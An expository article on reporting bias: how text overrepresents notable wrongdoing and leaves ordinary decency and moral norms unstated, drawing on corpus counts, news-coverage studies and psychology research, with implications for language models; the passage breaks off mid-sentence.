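# Reporting bias and unstated moral common sense in text corpora

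## What reporting bias is

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens, or is true, and how often people write that it does or is. In the standard example, the word "murdered" appears on the web about four times as often as "breathed", even though everybody breathes all day and very few people ever kill anyone. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains that people write to tell each other things, and breathing is so obvious that they rarely have a reason to mention it.

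The same selection seems to affect writing about moral conduct. Hardly anyone writes that a neighbour returned a ladder or that a meeting passed without violence, while thefts and betrayals are common in news and fiction. The rules behind ordinary decency are just as hard to find in writing, since adults do not tell each other not to push strangers down the stairs. Someone who learned how people behave only from writing would miss much of the evidence. Language models learn mainly from writing, so this old problem about common sense now raises a practical question about their moral judgement.

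### Corpora and language models

A corpus is a large body of text collected for study or for training a model. A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. Lupyan and colleagues (2026) point out in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that a program can learn that "morning" often follows "Good" from little more than a record of which words follow which. With a large enough model and corpus, the same procedure produces far more, beginning with a command of the language itself.

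Developers first train a language model on a very large corpus, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they train it further with instructions, ratings or rewards that shape its answers. Commonly used chatbots have gone through both stages. A skewed moral judgement in a chatbot may therefore come from the corpus or from the later training, and it is seldom possible to tell which from the answer alone.

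Language models pick up reporting bias in pretraining, which fits them to how often wordings appear in text. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. A writer may report the result as "The coin landed on Heads" or "Heads", and a model's probabilities for the two strings reflect how writers tend to phrase the result, not the coin's odds. Its probabilities for heads and tails should match the coin's only if the writer always reports the result. Models can overcome the skew of their corpus to some extent, according to studies cited in *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022).

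### Why writers leave out the obvious

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he treated talk as a cooperative activity in which each speaker contributes what the shared purpose requires at that point. His maxim of quantity has two rules. The first is that a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and the second is "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compared this to mending a car with a helper, who should hand over four screws when four are needed, not two or six.

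Grice had doubts about the rule against saying too much, since excess information might only waste time and the maxim "Be relevant" might already cover it. But he also saw that excess information could mislead, because a hearer may assume that the speaker had a reason for adding it. The paper's opening example is a moral one. Someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". This is true of nearly everyone who works in a bank, but saying it suggests that the friend is easily tempted or that his colleagues are treacherous.

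Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested whether readers reason this way. They wrote 24 short stories about everyday routines. In one, John comes home from the grocery store and his roommate remarks, "He paid the cashier!" Some participants saw the remark and others did not, and both groups rated how often John usually pays, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Averaged over the stories, the remark lowered the rating from 85.79 to 72.37. It changed the rating little (48 to 45.71) when the story had already said that John usually does not pay, which would be expected if the drop comes from readers looking for a reason to mention the obvious.

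Emphasis matters a good deal. With a full stop instead of an exclamation mark, the drop was only about five points (from 85.59 to 80.30). Each version had 700 participants, so this modest effect is probably real, but the stories dealt with routines in general, not moral conduct in particular. Still, a writer who mentions ordinary honesty runs a small risk of casting doubt on it, which gives people a reason beyond saving words to leave it unstated.

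How much a speaker needs to say also depends on the listener. *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?*, a study of how people describe objects, found that speakers use more redundant colour words with children than with adults. So people do state obvious things, but mostly to listeners who may not know them yet or who need help following.

### Counting murders, breaths and crashes

The figures in the murder example come from Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). The two computer scientists questioned an assumption in their field's work on programs that collect general knowledge from text, namely that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. Their counts come from a Google dataset of short word sequences, drawn from about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

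| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 | 3.9 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | hugged | 610,040 | 4.7 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 | 15 |
| eye(s) | 18,455,030 | spleen | 47,216 | 391 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 | 2.2 |

Nearly everyone has both eyes and a spleen, so the ratio of 391 cannot reflect a difference in the world. The counts for body parts cover phrases such as "my spleen" and "her eyes". For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme had official American figures for 2006 of one crash per 122,209 miles by motorcycle and one per 79.7 million miles by plane. Lateness is the closest of these cases to everyday morality, since being on time is a small obligation to whoever is waiting, but they had no figures for how often people are late.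 The count fits the idea that people take punctuality for granted, but it does not show how far writing exaggerates lateness.

The well-known comparison of murder with breathing is one of the rougher ones, because it counts past-tense word forms rather than events. "Murdered" includes killings in novels and repeated reports of the same crime, while "breathed" leaves out "breathing" and "took a breath". "Inhaled" appears almost six times as often as "exhaled" in the same dataset (984,613 against 168,985), though nobody does one without the other. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may have eyes". Its output reversed the order, with 41,215 instances of the claim that a person may breathe and 16,890 of the claim that a person may murder someone, partly because Knext discards claims about murder that lack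 a victim. The four-to-one ratio of "murdered" to "breathed" therefore describes only two words in one dataset. It is still true that nobody could work out real frequencies from such counts without further information.

### Five hypotheses about what people report

Gordon and Van Durme proposed five hypotheses to explain the pattern. The first is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. People mention that a pencil is blue or that a man has one leg, but not that a pencil is yellow or that a man has two legs. Gordon's doctoral thesis, *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, describes how this affected Watson, the question-answering system that competed on *Jeopardy!*. Given a clue about the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser, Watson answered "What is a leg?" The answer named the right body part but omitted that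 Eyser was missing it. The head of the project explained that the computer had no way to identify a missing leg as odd.

This hypothesis has the best direct support. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* covers nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs that people rated for how typical the feature is. Adults talking to adults, parents talking to children and the children themselves all used adjectives mainly for atypical features, as in "purple carrot". *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions* describes an experiment by Sedivy that also supports the hypothesis. Speakers told a partner which of two drawings to move, and did not need to mention colour to tell the drawings apart. The proportion who mentioned it anyway was roughly thirty percent lower for things with a predictable colour, such as yellow bananas, than for things without one, such as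 yellow cars.

The second hypothesis is that people report what they value even when it is unsurprising. An account of a forest fire will give the homes destroyed and the people killed, but probably not the number of chipmunks. The third is that people leave out unusual facts if they are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left bicep. These two hypotheses suggest that reporting bias does not inflate all wrongdoing equally. People write about a murder because it is both unexpected and important, but almost nobody will write about a borrowed pen that was never returned, so petty wrongs may be missing from text along with ordinary decency. Importance can also lead people to report good news more often than bad. People wrote "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race" (66,011 against 10,430), although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

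The fourth hypothesis is that the bias varies with genre. Sports pages over-report matches, and the *Wall Street Journal* over-reports other things, so the mix of sources in a corpus affects which distortions it contains. The last hypothesis concerns knowledge so basic that people never state it. Gordon and Van Durme's examples are mostly physical (a solid object keeps its shape; nobody can walk through a wall), with a few about motives, such as that people act to avoid suffering, but none is a moral rule. Moral rules such as "people shouldn't push each other down the stairs" plausibly go unstated too, but their counts do not test this. They thought unstated knowledge could still be recovered, and listed sentence constructions that imply it, such as "Both my legs hurt".

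### The basic relation

The mechanism comes down to a multiplication. Let the reporting rate be the share of events of one kind that get written about. The amount of text about that kind is then proportional to its true frequency times its reporting rate:

share of text about a kind of event = (its frequency × its reporting rate) ÷ (the sum of frequency × reporting rate over all the kinds compared)

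Suppose people make 1,000 promises, keep 950 and break 50. If they write about 1% of the kept promises and half of the broken ones, their writing will cover about 10 kept promises and 25 broken ones.

| Invented figures | Kept | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Promises in life | 950 | 50 |
| Reporting rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Promises in text | 9.5 | 25 |
| Share in life | 95% | 5% |
| Share in text | about 28% | about 72% |

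No writer in this example lies or exaggerates. The distortion comes entirely from the difference between the two reporting rates, and only the ratio between those rates matters. In life there are 19 kept promises for each broken one, but writers here are 50 times as likely to report a broken promise as a kept one, so the text contains about 2.6 broken promises (50 ÷ 19) for each kept one. Any ratio above 19 would have put broken promises in the majority. If people wrote half as much about both kinds of promise, broken ones would still make up 72% of the promises in the text. A larger corpus from writers with the same habits would not change that share either, which is why Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) stress in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the human behaviour behind reporting bias does not change with scale.

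The arithmetic is messier with real text, because one event can produce thousands of mentions and a novel can describe a crime that never took place. As a rough estimate, dividing the mentions in the Google data by the number of American crashes in 2006 gives about 0.4 mentions per car crash, 2.7 per motorcycle crash and 7,300 per plane crash. The absolute numbers mean little, since the web text is not limited to one country or year, but the gap between motorcycles and planes is a factor of more than 2,500, which is probably too wide for that mismatch to explain. For murder and breathing, the difference in mentions per event must be far larger than the fourfold difference in how often the words appear, because one adult takes about 20,000 breaths a day.

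Anyone who knew the reporting rates could work back from mentions to actual promises: 9.5 divided by 1/100 is 950 kept, and 25 divided by 1/2 is 50 broken. But the text does not contain the rates. A society in which people broke 72% of their promises, and wrote about kept and broken ones equally often, would produce the same mixture of mentions. Rudinger (2017), in the lecture slides *Bias in Text*, frames this as a problem of inferring the world from text, which requires some account of how people decide what to say. The slides describe an attempt from computer vision by Misra and colleagues, whose program first estimates whether an object is present in a photograph and then, separately, whether a person writing a caption would mention it. These two estimates correspond to frequency and reporting rate. The program's results can be checked against the photograph, but there is usually no comparable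 record of promises.

### Frequency, mention and approval

It is easy to confuse how often people do something, how often they write about it, and whether they think it is right. The moral frequency of a right or wrong act is how often people actually do it. Psychologists call what people generally do a descriptive norm, and what people think one ought to do an injunctive norm.

How common an act is, how often it is mentioned and whether people approve of it can combine in almost any way, so frequent mention is not a sign that an act is common or that it is wrong. Keeping a promise is common and approved of, but rarely mentioned. Driving slightly over the speed limit is also common and seldom mentioned, but it is against the rules. Rescuing someone from a burning house is rare and admired, and the local paper will almost certainly cover it.

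A corpus can also be misleading about one of the three quantities while being accurate about another. People who write about a murder usually make clear that murder is terrible. Thousands of such accounts could lead a model to overestimate how many murders there are while still learning that murder is wrong. If the model then approved of a murder, the excess of murder stories would not explain this well on its own. To blame reporting bias for a moral error, one has to say which of the three quantities the model got wrong and how the selection of text would have caused that mistake.

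### What reporting bias is not

Social prejudice in text is a separate problem from reporting bias, though the two often occur together. Rudinger's slides cover both. For prejudice, they draw on work by Caliskan and colleagues, who examined word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings reproduced associations that psychologists find in people, such as men's names with careers and women's names with family. Some of the associations were accurate in a narrow sense, because the link between occupations and gender followed American labour statistics. Text can therefore carry a stereotype while matching real frequencies, and it can misstate how often people breathe without being prejudiced. Reporting bias can contribute to prejudice when reporting rates differ between groups. If newspapers cover burglaries by immigrants more readily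 than the same burglaries by locals, the difference in coverage feeds a prejudice about who commits crime.

Reporting bias is a property of a whole corpus, whereas toxic content, such as slurs, threats and harassment, occurs in particular passages that a developer can try to filter out. A sober court report of a stabbing and a novel about adultery are not toxic, but both add to the excess of wrongdoing over ordinary decency in the corpus. Removing toxic passages would not add the missing accounts of everyday good conduct, such as people keeping promises.

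In medicine and other sciences, "reporting bias" often has a narrower meaning, which is that researchers or journals publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. The arithmetic is the same, since a drug looks better than it is when successful trials are reported at a higher rate than failed ones. But doctors need to know about failed trials, so withholding them breaks the first half of Grice's maxim, to say as much as is needed. Leaving out that the shopper paid follows the second half, to say no more than is needed. Researchers can also be required to register every trial before it starts, while no such register exists for everyday acts like making a promise.

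## Whether text really contains more wrongdoing than life does

Governments count deaths, and killings are among the wrongs most likely to be recorded. Researchers can therefore compare news coverage of killings with the actual number, and they find that the news vastly exaggerates how common killings are. There is less evidence on everyday conduct, but most of it also suggests that text overrepresents wrongdoing. The well-known finding that people use more pleasant words than unpleasant ones in news, songs and tweets seems to contradict this.

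### Deaths and the news

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with coverage of those causes that year in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covers the twelve leading causes of death plus drug overdoses, homicide and terrorism. These fifteen causes accounted for 76% of all deaths, and the percentages below are shares of the total for these fifteen.

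| Cause | Share of deaths | Share of *New York Times* coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 29% | 2.8% |
| Cancer | 27% | 4.1% |
| Accidents | 7.8% | 9.7% |
| Homicide | under 1% | about 40% |
| Terrorism | about 0.0007% | about 12% |

The table's coverage shares for homicide and terrorism are approximations derived from ratios reported by Our World in Data. Homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000. Heart disease's share of coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths, so each homicide received more than 400 times as much coverage as each death from heart disease. These disparities were nearly the same across the three outlets, despite their different politics.

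One explanation for why news covers murder more than heart disease is close to Gordon and Van Durme's idea that people leave out what everyone expects. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each day, whereas each murder has a different victim and story.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact ratios. Acisu (2025), in the methodology for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, explains that the count covers articles that mention a cause several times, whether or not anyone died. The search terms for homicide include "assault", "shooting" and "violent crime", so a report of a shooting that everyone survived could count as coverage of homicide. Even if only one in ten of these articles concerned an actual killing, homicide would still have several times its proportionate share. The terrorism figure is much less reliable,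 because the count included articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts in 2023, the year of the Hamas attack on Israel, while the 16 deaths were only those in the United States.

Such ratios can vary widely between comparisons. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that in an earlier comparison Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, found homicide overrepresented in the news by a factor of about 31 and terrorism by a factor of 3,900. His homicide ratio is fairly close to the newer one, but his terrorism ratio is very different. When Acisu repeated the newer search on more than 200 American news sources, the overall results were much the same.

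The *Times* covered accidents nearly in proportion to the deaths they caused, even though accidents are sudden and often dramatic, so perhaps journalists want a culprit as well as a shock. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the deaths include falls at home, which the search terms don't cover.

The comparison also has a more basic limit because it sets killing against disease, not against decent conduct. The news clearly gives one kind of wrong, killing, far more coverage than its frequency warrants, but mortality statistics cannot show whether it also neglects decent conduct.

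### What people do and what they hear about

Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues (2014), in *Morality in everyday life*, came closer to ordinary conduct by questioning people as they went about their day. They recruited 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada and signalled them by phone at five random times a day, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., for three days. Each time, participants reported whether in the past hour they had done, been the target of, witnessed or learned about a moral or immoral act, and typed a description of it. They answered "none of the above" about 71% of the time.

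The 13,240 responses included 2,029 moral events and 1,799 immoral ones, a nearly even split. But the balance depended on how participants knew of the event. They were more likely to report doing or receiving a good act than a bad one. Acts they had only learned about, through gossip or otherwise, were more than twice as likely to be bad as good.

This is probably the most direct evidence that people are more likely to pass on accounts of wrongdoing than of good deeds, because the same people supplied both sides of the comparison, using their own idea of what counts as moral. Much of what they heard must have come from talk rather than text, so the result applies to writing only if writers choose their subjects in a similar way. People also like to think well of themselves, which may have inflated the good deeds they reported doing, but that does not so easily explain why they reported receiving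 more good than bad.

Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) raise another problem with the method in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. Asking people about morality repeatedly makes them look for it, so they may report more of it than they would otherwise have noticed. But the diary probably missed a great deal of good conduct. Someone who queued for coffee and paid for it probably answered "none of the above". If so, the diary also had a reporting bias, and the real balance of everyday conduct is better than the one it recorded.

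Atari and colleagues also measured how much of what people say concerns morality. Their American participants guessed that about 21.5% of their conversations did. A phone app recorded 542 other people at random moments, and human coders found moral content in 4.7% of the 50,961 transcribed snippets. A trained classifier found it in 2.2% of 111,886 Facebook posts. The people recorded were not typical, since they included cancer patients and adults who had just separated from a spouse, and the coders who labelled posts for the classifier agreed only moderately. But both figures are so far below the guess that these flaws probably don't explain the whole gap. So even if people mention bad acts more readily than good ones, most of what they say and write isn't about morality.

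Crockett (2017), in *Moral outrage in the digital age*, reanalysed Hofmann's data to see where people had come across immoral acts. Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel (2024), in *Morality in the anthropocene*, report from this analysis that people were more likely to learn of an immoral act online than from print, television and radio combined. Acts they encountered online also provoked more outrage than those they encountered in person or in traditional media. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that the wrongs people read about online are more extreme, as one would expect if users and platforms pass on the worst cases. However, the first result may partly reflect how much time participants spent online, and the outrage may partly reflect how people write posts.

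There is some evidence that readers misjudge anger in text. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared the outrage readers saw in social media messages with the outrage the writers said they had felt. Readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, especially readers who spent more time on social media learning about politics.

### The market for bad news

Readers' choices may partly explain the selection. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 experiments that Upworthy, a website known for click-bait, had run on its readers. In each experiment, the site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. The experiments included more than 53,000 headlines in total. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the rate of clicks by 2.3%, and each positive word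 lowered it by 1.0%.

Negative words increase clicks on headlines, but only slightly. On average, people clicked on a headline about 1.39% of the times it appeared, and one more negative word would raise that to about 1.42%. An editor with millions of readers might still want the extra clicks. But all the headlines in each experiment led to the same story, so the results measure only the effect of wording and cannot show whether editors pick worse events to write about. And although negative words drew more clicks, positive words were slightly more common in the headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%.

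Such a count may reveal little about the event, as two headlines for the same story show. The first asked readers to imagine being raped at work while their boss tried to silence them, and the second asked for twelve minutes from anyone who supports the troops. The researchers' word list classified the first as negative because of "raped" and the second as positive because of "support". Readers clicked on the first 0.92% of the time and the second 0.21%. The list also counted "kind" as positive in a headline that called a question "kind of important".

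### Why pleasant words still outnumber unpleasant ones

In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) found the same tilt towards positive words on a far larger scale. They assembled 24 corpora in ten languages from books, news, social media, subtitles, song lyrics and the web, and took the 5,000 to 10,000 most common words from each. Native speakers gave each word 50 ratings for how it made them feel, from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. In all 24 corpora the median word scored above 5, and the tilt was about as strong among the rarer words as among the most frequent. One of their sources was the *New York Times*, where homicide and terrorism take up about half the coverage of causes of death.

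Both findings can be true because one is about words and the other is about events. Suppose a report of a murder includes the sentence "Her loving family thanked the brave friends who tried to save her from the killer." It contains perhaps six pleasant words (loving, family, thanked, brave, friends, save) and one unpleasant one, but the main events are a murder and a failed rescue. Many positive words also don't describe conduct. The most common ones in the Upworthy headlines were "love", "pretty" and "beautiful", and a text can use them often without reporting any good deeds.

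Dodds and colleagues do not claim that every text leans positive. They applied the same method to *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and both novels score low at the end. Counts of single words are just as poor a guide when they make life look worse than it is, as when "murdered" appears more often than "breathed".

Writers may find little to say about good conduct because good things resemble one another more than bad things do. Koch, Alves and colleagues (2016) reported this difference in *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity*. In most of their studies, participants arranged items on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and they placed positive items closer to each other than negative ones. This held for words and for events from the participants' own lives, which they had recorded over seven days. Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's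 Great Diversity*, describes a check that relies less on judgements of similarity. Among 40 positive and negative words, the positive ones appeared together more often than the negative ones, both on web pages and in passages from 738 books.

In *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026) review two explanations. One is that good things usually lie in a middle range with a bad extreme on either side, as a comfortable temperature lies between freezing and scorching. The other, called the Anna Karenina principle, is that something is good only if all its aspects are good. Promises fit the second explanation well, because a person has to do what they promised, in full and on time, to keep one, but can break it by forgetting, stalling, doing half the job or lying about having done it.

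Accounts of kept promises will therefore be much alike, while accounts of broken ones may differ. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, gives the example of trips to the dentist, which people do not dwell on if most of them are uneventful. Such similarity among good events would help to explain why good conduct is so rarely reported. It would also explain how a corpus can have more positive words overall and still describe a wider variety of bad events. *Is good more alike than bad?*, a study of how people judge fictitious politicians, cites earlier research finding that people use positive words more often but have a more varied vocabulary for what goes wrong.

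None of this work counted moral acts in text, so the idea that similar events are reported less often remains a conjecture. Freyer and colleagues also point out that the field has no clear definition of "good" and "bad", and that many of its similarity measures rely on people's impressions.

### How genres differ

Of the genres discussed here, only news can be checked against an outside count of wrongdoing. The lean of the others is judged from their purpose, not measured.

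Court records probably lean furthest towards wrongdoing, because a court usually sits only when somebody alleges a wrong. Millions of people repay their loans without any court recording it. Disputed cases are also overrepresented in published judgments, since a judge has less to explain after a guilty plea.

Advice forums overrepresent quarrels, but not the worst crimes. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* defines such dilemmas as difficult situations in which the morally right action is uncertain, and many people presumably turn to a forum because they are uncertain. Hardly anyone asks strangers whether it was wrong to pay for lunch, or whether it would be wrong to poison a colleague. The forums therefore mostly leave out clear cases of both right and wrong, which matters for the datasets built from them.

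Novelists need trouble for their plots, and a detective story requires a crime, usually a murder. Audiences enjoy such stories. Our World in Data notes that crime dramas are among the most successful television series and true crime is among the most popular kinds of podcast. Fiction also contains more courage and sacrifice than life does, so it overrepresents dramatic conduct of every sort.

Encyclopedias select topics for their importance. They have articles on wars, massacres and notorious criminals, but also on vaccines and the founders of charities, while articles on beetles or villages need not mention moral conduct. Encyclopedias therefore probably overrepresent extreme acts, both good and bad, and contain almost nothing about how most people ordinarily behave.

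Manuals describe ordinary right action more than wrongdoing. Cookery books and staff handbooks set out the correct procedure step by step because the reader does not know it yet. But a handbook rule that employees should claim only their real expenses is an injunctive norm and does not show how many of them comply.

Religious texts state some basic rules that adults otherwise rarely bother to mention, such as not to steal and not to kill. They describe few uneventful days but many transgressions, often to illustrate the rules. The first murder in the Bible, for example, comes as early as the fourth chapter of Genesis.

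Adults state the obvious to children too. According to *Quantifying the emergence of moral foundational lexicon in child language development*, parents often tell a child that something is dirty without voicing any moral concern, yet adults in a survey judged such remarks morally relevant. Picture books about sharing and saying sorry probably state the obvious as well, although fairy tales have plenty of villains, such as wolves and wicked stepmothers. Among texts for adults, obituaries and letters of recommendation heavily emphasize virtue because their writers deliberately leave out faults.

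### Wrongs that seldom reach text

The same selection that fills the news with murder keeps many other wrongs out of text, including serious ones. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* lists infidelity, tax evasion and alcohol abuse among the norm violations that people typically conceal. A successful tax fraud produces no news story because nobody outside it knows it happened, so the frauds that are reported may well be larger or clumsier than the rest.

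Shame can keep a wrong out of text even when several people know about it. Someone abused by a relative may tell nobody, and the rest of the family may help keep it quiet. A serious wrong like this can be less likely to be reported than a trivial one, the opposite of what the coverage of murder would suggest.

Wrongs that a society accepts are a different case, because writers may mention them openly and often without judging them to be wrong. American slaveholders placed newspaper advertisements for the return of people who had escaped from them. The advertisements record the wrong in detail but present it as a matter of lost property. Anyone who counted only the acts that writers of the time condemned would miss nearly all of this wrongdoing.

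Concealed wrongs are also the hardest to check against an outside measure. Homicide makes a good test because a death usually leaves a body and an official record. Government figures for tax evasion or domestic abuse omit many of the same cases that are also missing from text. The factor of 43 for homicide therefore can't be applied to other wrongs, and for some of them the true factor may be below one.

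### A narrower claim

Most everyday talk and posting does not concern moral conduct at all, and common words lean towards the pleasant, so text does not consist mostly of wrongdoing. The evidence supports the narrower claim that when people report what others have done, they pick out serious, visible wrongs much more readily than ordinary decency. This has been measured for killings, which make up a larger share of American news coverage of deaths than of deaths themselves. For everyday acts, the claim rests mainly on one diary study of what people did, received and heard about. For most other genres, it is inferred from the purpose of the writing. The claim is probably false for wrongs that people manage to hide.

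## How an unstated norm leaves traces in text

People can reveal a rule in writing without stating it. Someone who writes "she forgot to give the ladder back" doesn't state that borrowers should return things, but the sentence makes little sense unless they should. A learner, whether a child, a foreigner or a computer program, can use such remarks to infer norms that hardly anyone writes down. If writers leave out what readers can work out, omissions are also evidence, but only for a learner who knows why the writer left something out.

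### What counts as an unstated norm

An unstated norm is a rule that nearly everyone in a community accepts but seldom states, because they assume everyone knows it. The rule against pushing people down the stairs is an example. Some other norms are hard to find in text only because the subject rarely comes up. Few people write about what to do with a lost racing pigeon, but those who do will state the rules outright, so a learner only has to find the right page.

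Unlike unstated norms, disputed norms give a learner plenty of statements, but these contradict each other, as in arguments about whether adult children should pay for their parents' care. With a taboo, people agree on the norm but avoid the whole subject. Most families never discuss the rule against incest, and they also avoid jokes, excuses and passing remarks about it, so a taboo can keep both the rule and its indirect traces out of text.

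A disputed norm can also become an unstated one. People argued for decades about smoking in restaurants, but in many countries hardly anyone needs to now. A corpus that covers those decades will contain far more of the argument than of the agreement that followed.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Writers may leave an act unmentioned because it is obviously fine, obviously wrong or too trivial, or because nobody has ever thought of it. A visit to the dentist can include all four cases. Writers don't bother to say that a dentist may put her fingers in a stranger's mouth, though this would be an assault almost anywhere else. Nor do they say that she must not search a sedated patient's handbag. A man in the waiting room who takes three magazines while other patients have none is being a little selfish, but this is not worth recording. Hardly anyone has considered whether the dentist may keep a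 scan of a patient's teeth and print a copy as an ornament for her desk, so the lack of text about it doesn't reflect a shared judgement.

A learner who took silence in text as permission would wrongly conclude that taking someone's handbag is acceptable, while one who took it as prohibition would conclude that a dentist may not touch a patient's mouth. General rules only partly solve this problem. Text does contain the rule against stealing, which covers the handbag. It also contains the rule against touching people without their consent, but a learner can apply that rule correctly to the dentist only by knowing that a patient who sits down in the chair and opens his mouth has consented, which people rarely write down.

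### Sentences that take a norm for granted

A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted and expects the listener to accept. One test is whether a listener could reasonably interrupt with "Wait a minute, I didn't know that." Gordon uses "I forgot the money to buy groceries" to derive the general claim that a person may use money to buy things. The sentence about the ladder works the same way, because "forgot" presupposes that there was something to be done. That could be a duty or only a plan, as when a burglar forgets to wear gloves, so a learner needs other evidence to tell which it was.

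Writers also use "but" and "yet" to signal that something expected did not happen, which Gordon calls a disconfirmed expectation. "She found the wallet but kept the money" suggests that people who find a wallet normally return the money. *Discovering Commonsense Entailment Rules Implicit in Sentences* (Gordon and Schubert, 2011) describes a program that collected such expectations by searching for eight sentence patterns around cues such as "but didn't" and "hoping to". The program usually reversed what came after the "but". From a sentence about a ship that ran out its guns but did not fire, it derived the rule that such a ship may fire a shot.

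The same reversal turns the wallet sentence into "If a person finds a wallet, she may not keep the money." "May not" can mean "might not" or "is not allowed to", and the evidence is ambiguous in the same way. The program's rules are predictions about what happens, so at best they give a descriptive norm. "She found the wallet but it was empty" has the same form but involves no moral norm.

Some of the expectations are prejudices. The program derived "If a female is poor, then she may not be proud" from "She was poor but proud". In other sentences, "but" only contrasts something good with something bad, as in "He is very clever but eccentric". The program could detect this for pairs of adjectives by looking them up in a list of positive and negative words, but not for whole clauses. Gordon and Schubert's example of the harder case is a moral one, about a government that knew something would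 happen "but did not want to admit to it". A learner could take this to mean that governments usually admit what they know, or only that this one was well informed and dishonest.

Two judges rated 100 of the program's rules from personal blog stories on a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), and their averages were 1.84 and 2.45. Most of the rules seemed plausible, but the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.55. Among the examples that both judges rated best, the closest to a norm was that a person who texts a man may get a reply. This kind of evidence is also sparse, because a particular pair of clauses will probably appear only once. Language models might be able to pool many such sentences. However, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) reports a test in which adding disconfirmed expectations usually made the models worse at choosing likely outcomes.

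A third clue is what Gordon calls an implicit denial, a statement which suggests that things are often otherwise. "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have them, and "He left without thanking anyone" implies that guests usually say thank you. The method goes wrong when the writer mentions good behavior. "We found an honest builder" suggests that most builders are dishonest, much as the remark about paying the cashier lowered readers' estimates of how often John pays. The sentence about the builder still shows that people want builders to be honest, so a learner could infer the right injunctive norm from it but the wrong descriptive norm.

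Gordon also uses sentences about gaps in time. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep at least daily, and "He hadn't rung his mother in months" implies that sons ring more often than that. Writers sometimes mention ordinary conduct to identify someone, as in "the neighbour who brought the ladder back". But these phrases also over-represent unusual events. Gordon notes that text contains many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

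### Reactions to good and bad conduct

Excuses, apologies, thanks, surprise and sanctions are probably better evidence of moral norms, because most of them involve praise or blame and not just expectation. For example, the invented excuse "I would have come to the funeral, but they cancelled my flight" implies that the writer ought to have come and that a cancelled flight is a good enough reason not to. A large collection of excuses would therefore reveal the exceptions to a norm as well as the norm. Not every excuse reflects a moral norm, since people also make excuses for skipping the gym, which wrongs nobody. False excuses can still show which reasons count as good ones, because a liar will choose an excuse that other people are likely to accept.

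In an apology such as "I'm sorry I read your letter", the writer names the act and admits that it was wrong. Other apologies reveal less about which acts are wrong. Gordon and Schubert's example "Joe apologized repeatedly, hoping to be forgiven" shows what apologies are for, but not what Joe did. "I'm sorry for your loss" is not an admission of wrongdoing, and some people apologise when a stranger treads on their foot. Written apologies may also be mostly for small wrongs, because admitting a serious one can lead to legal action.

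Thanks show that an act was welcome, but not whether it was a duty. People thank a bus driver for doing a job and a stranger for risking his life, so "Thank you for handing in my wallet" could be thanks for a duty or for something beyond it. Surprise is even less reliable because it shows only what the writer expected people to do. "I couldn't believe he read my diary" suggests that people leave diaries alone, but "I couldn't believe the money was still there" suggests that people who find wallets empty them. The second writer may still be sure that finders ought to return the money.

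A sanction is a negative reaction, such as gossip, confrontation or avoidance, to a breach of a norm. "He left her with the bill, and nobody invited him again" shows that other people cared about what he did, which an apology alone cannot show. But groups also shun people for reporting a thief or marrying outside their religion. A learner can infer from a sanction what a group enforces, but the enforced norm may be wrong, and the group's members may privately disagree with it.

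Apart from thanks, these reactions mostly appear after something has gone wrong. The excess of wrongdoing in text can therefore help a learner find the rules, even though it exaggerates how often people break them. Norms that almost nobody breaks should leave the fewest traces.

### Learning from what a writer leaves out

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011) also treated omissions as evidence in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*. They wanted a program to learn general rules from news stories, such as the rule that if one football team wins a game, the other loses. Reporters seldom state both halves of such a rule, because readers who know who won can work out who lost.

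Their model keeps apart whether a fact is true and whether the writer mentions it. Suppose that readers know a background rule, "if P, then usually Q". The model then makes two assumptions about a writer who has mentioned P:

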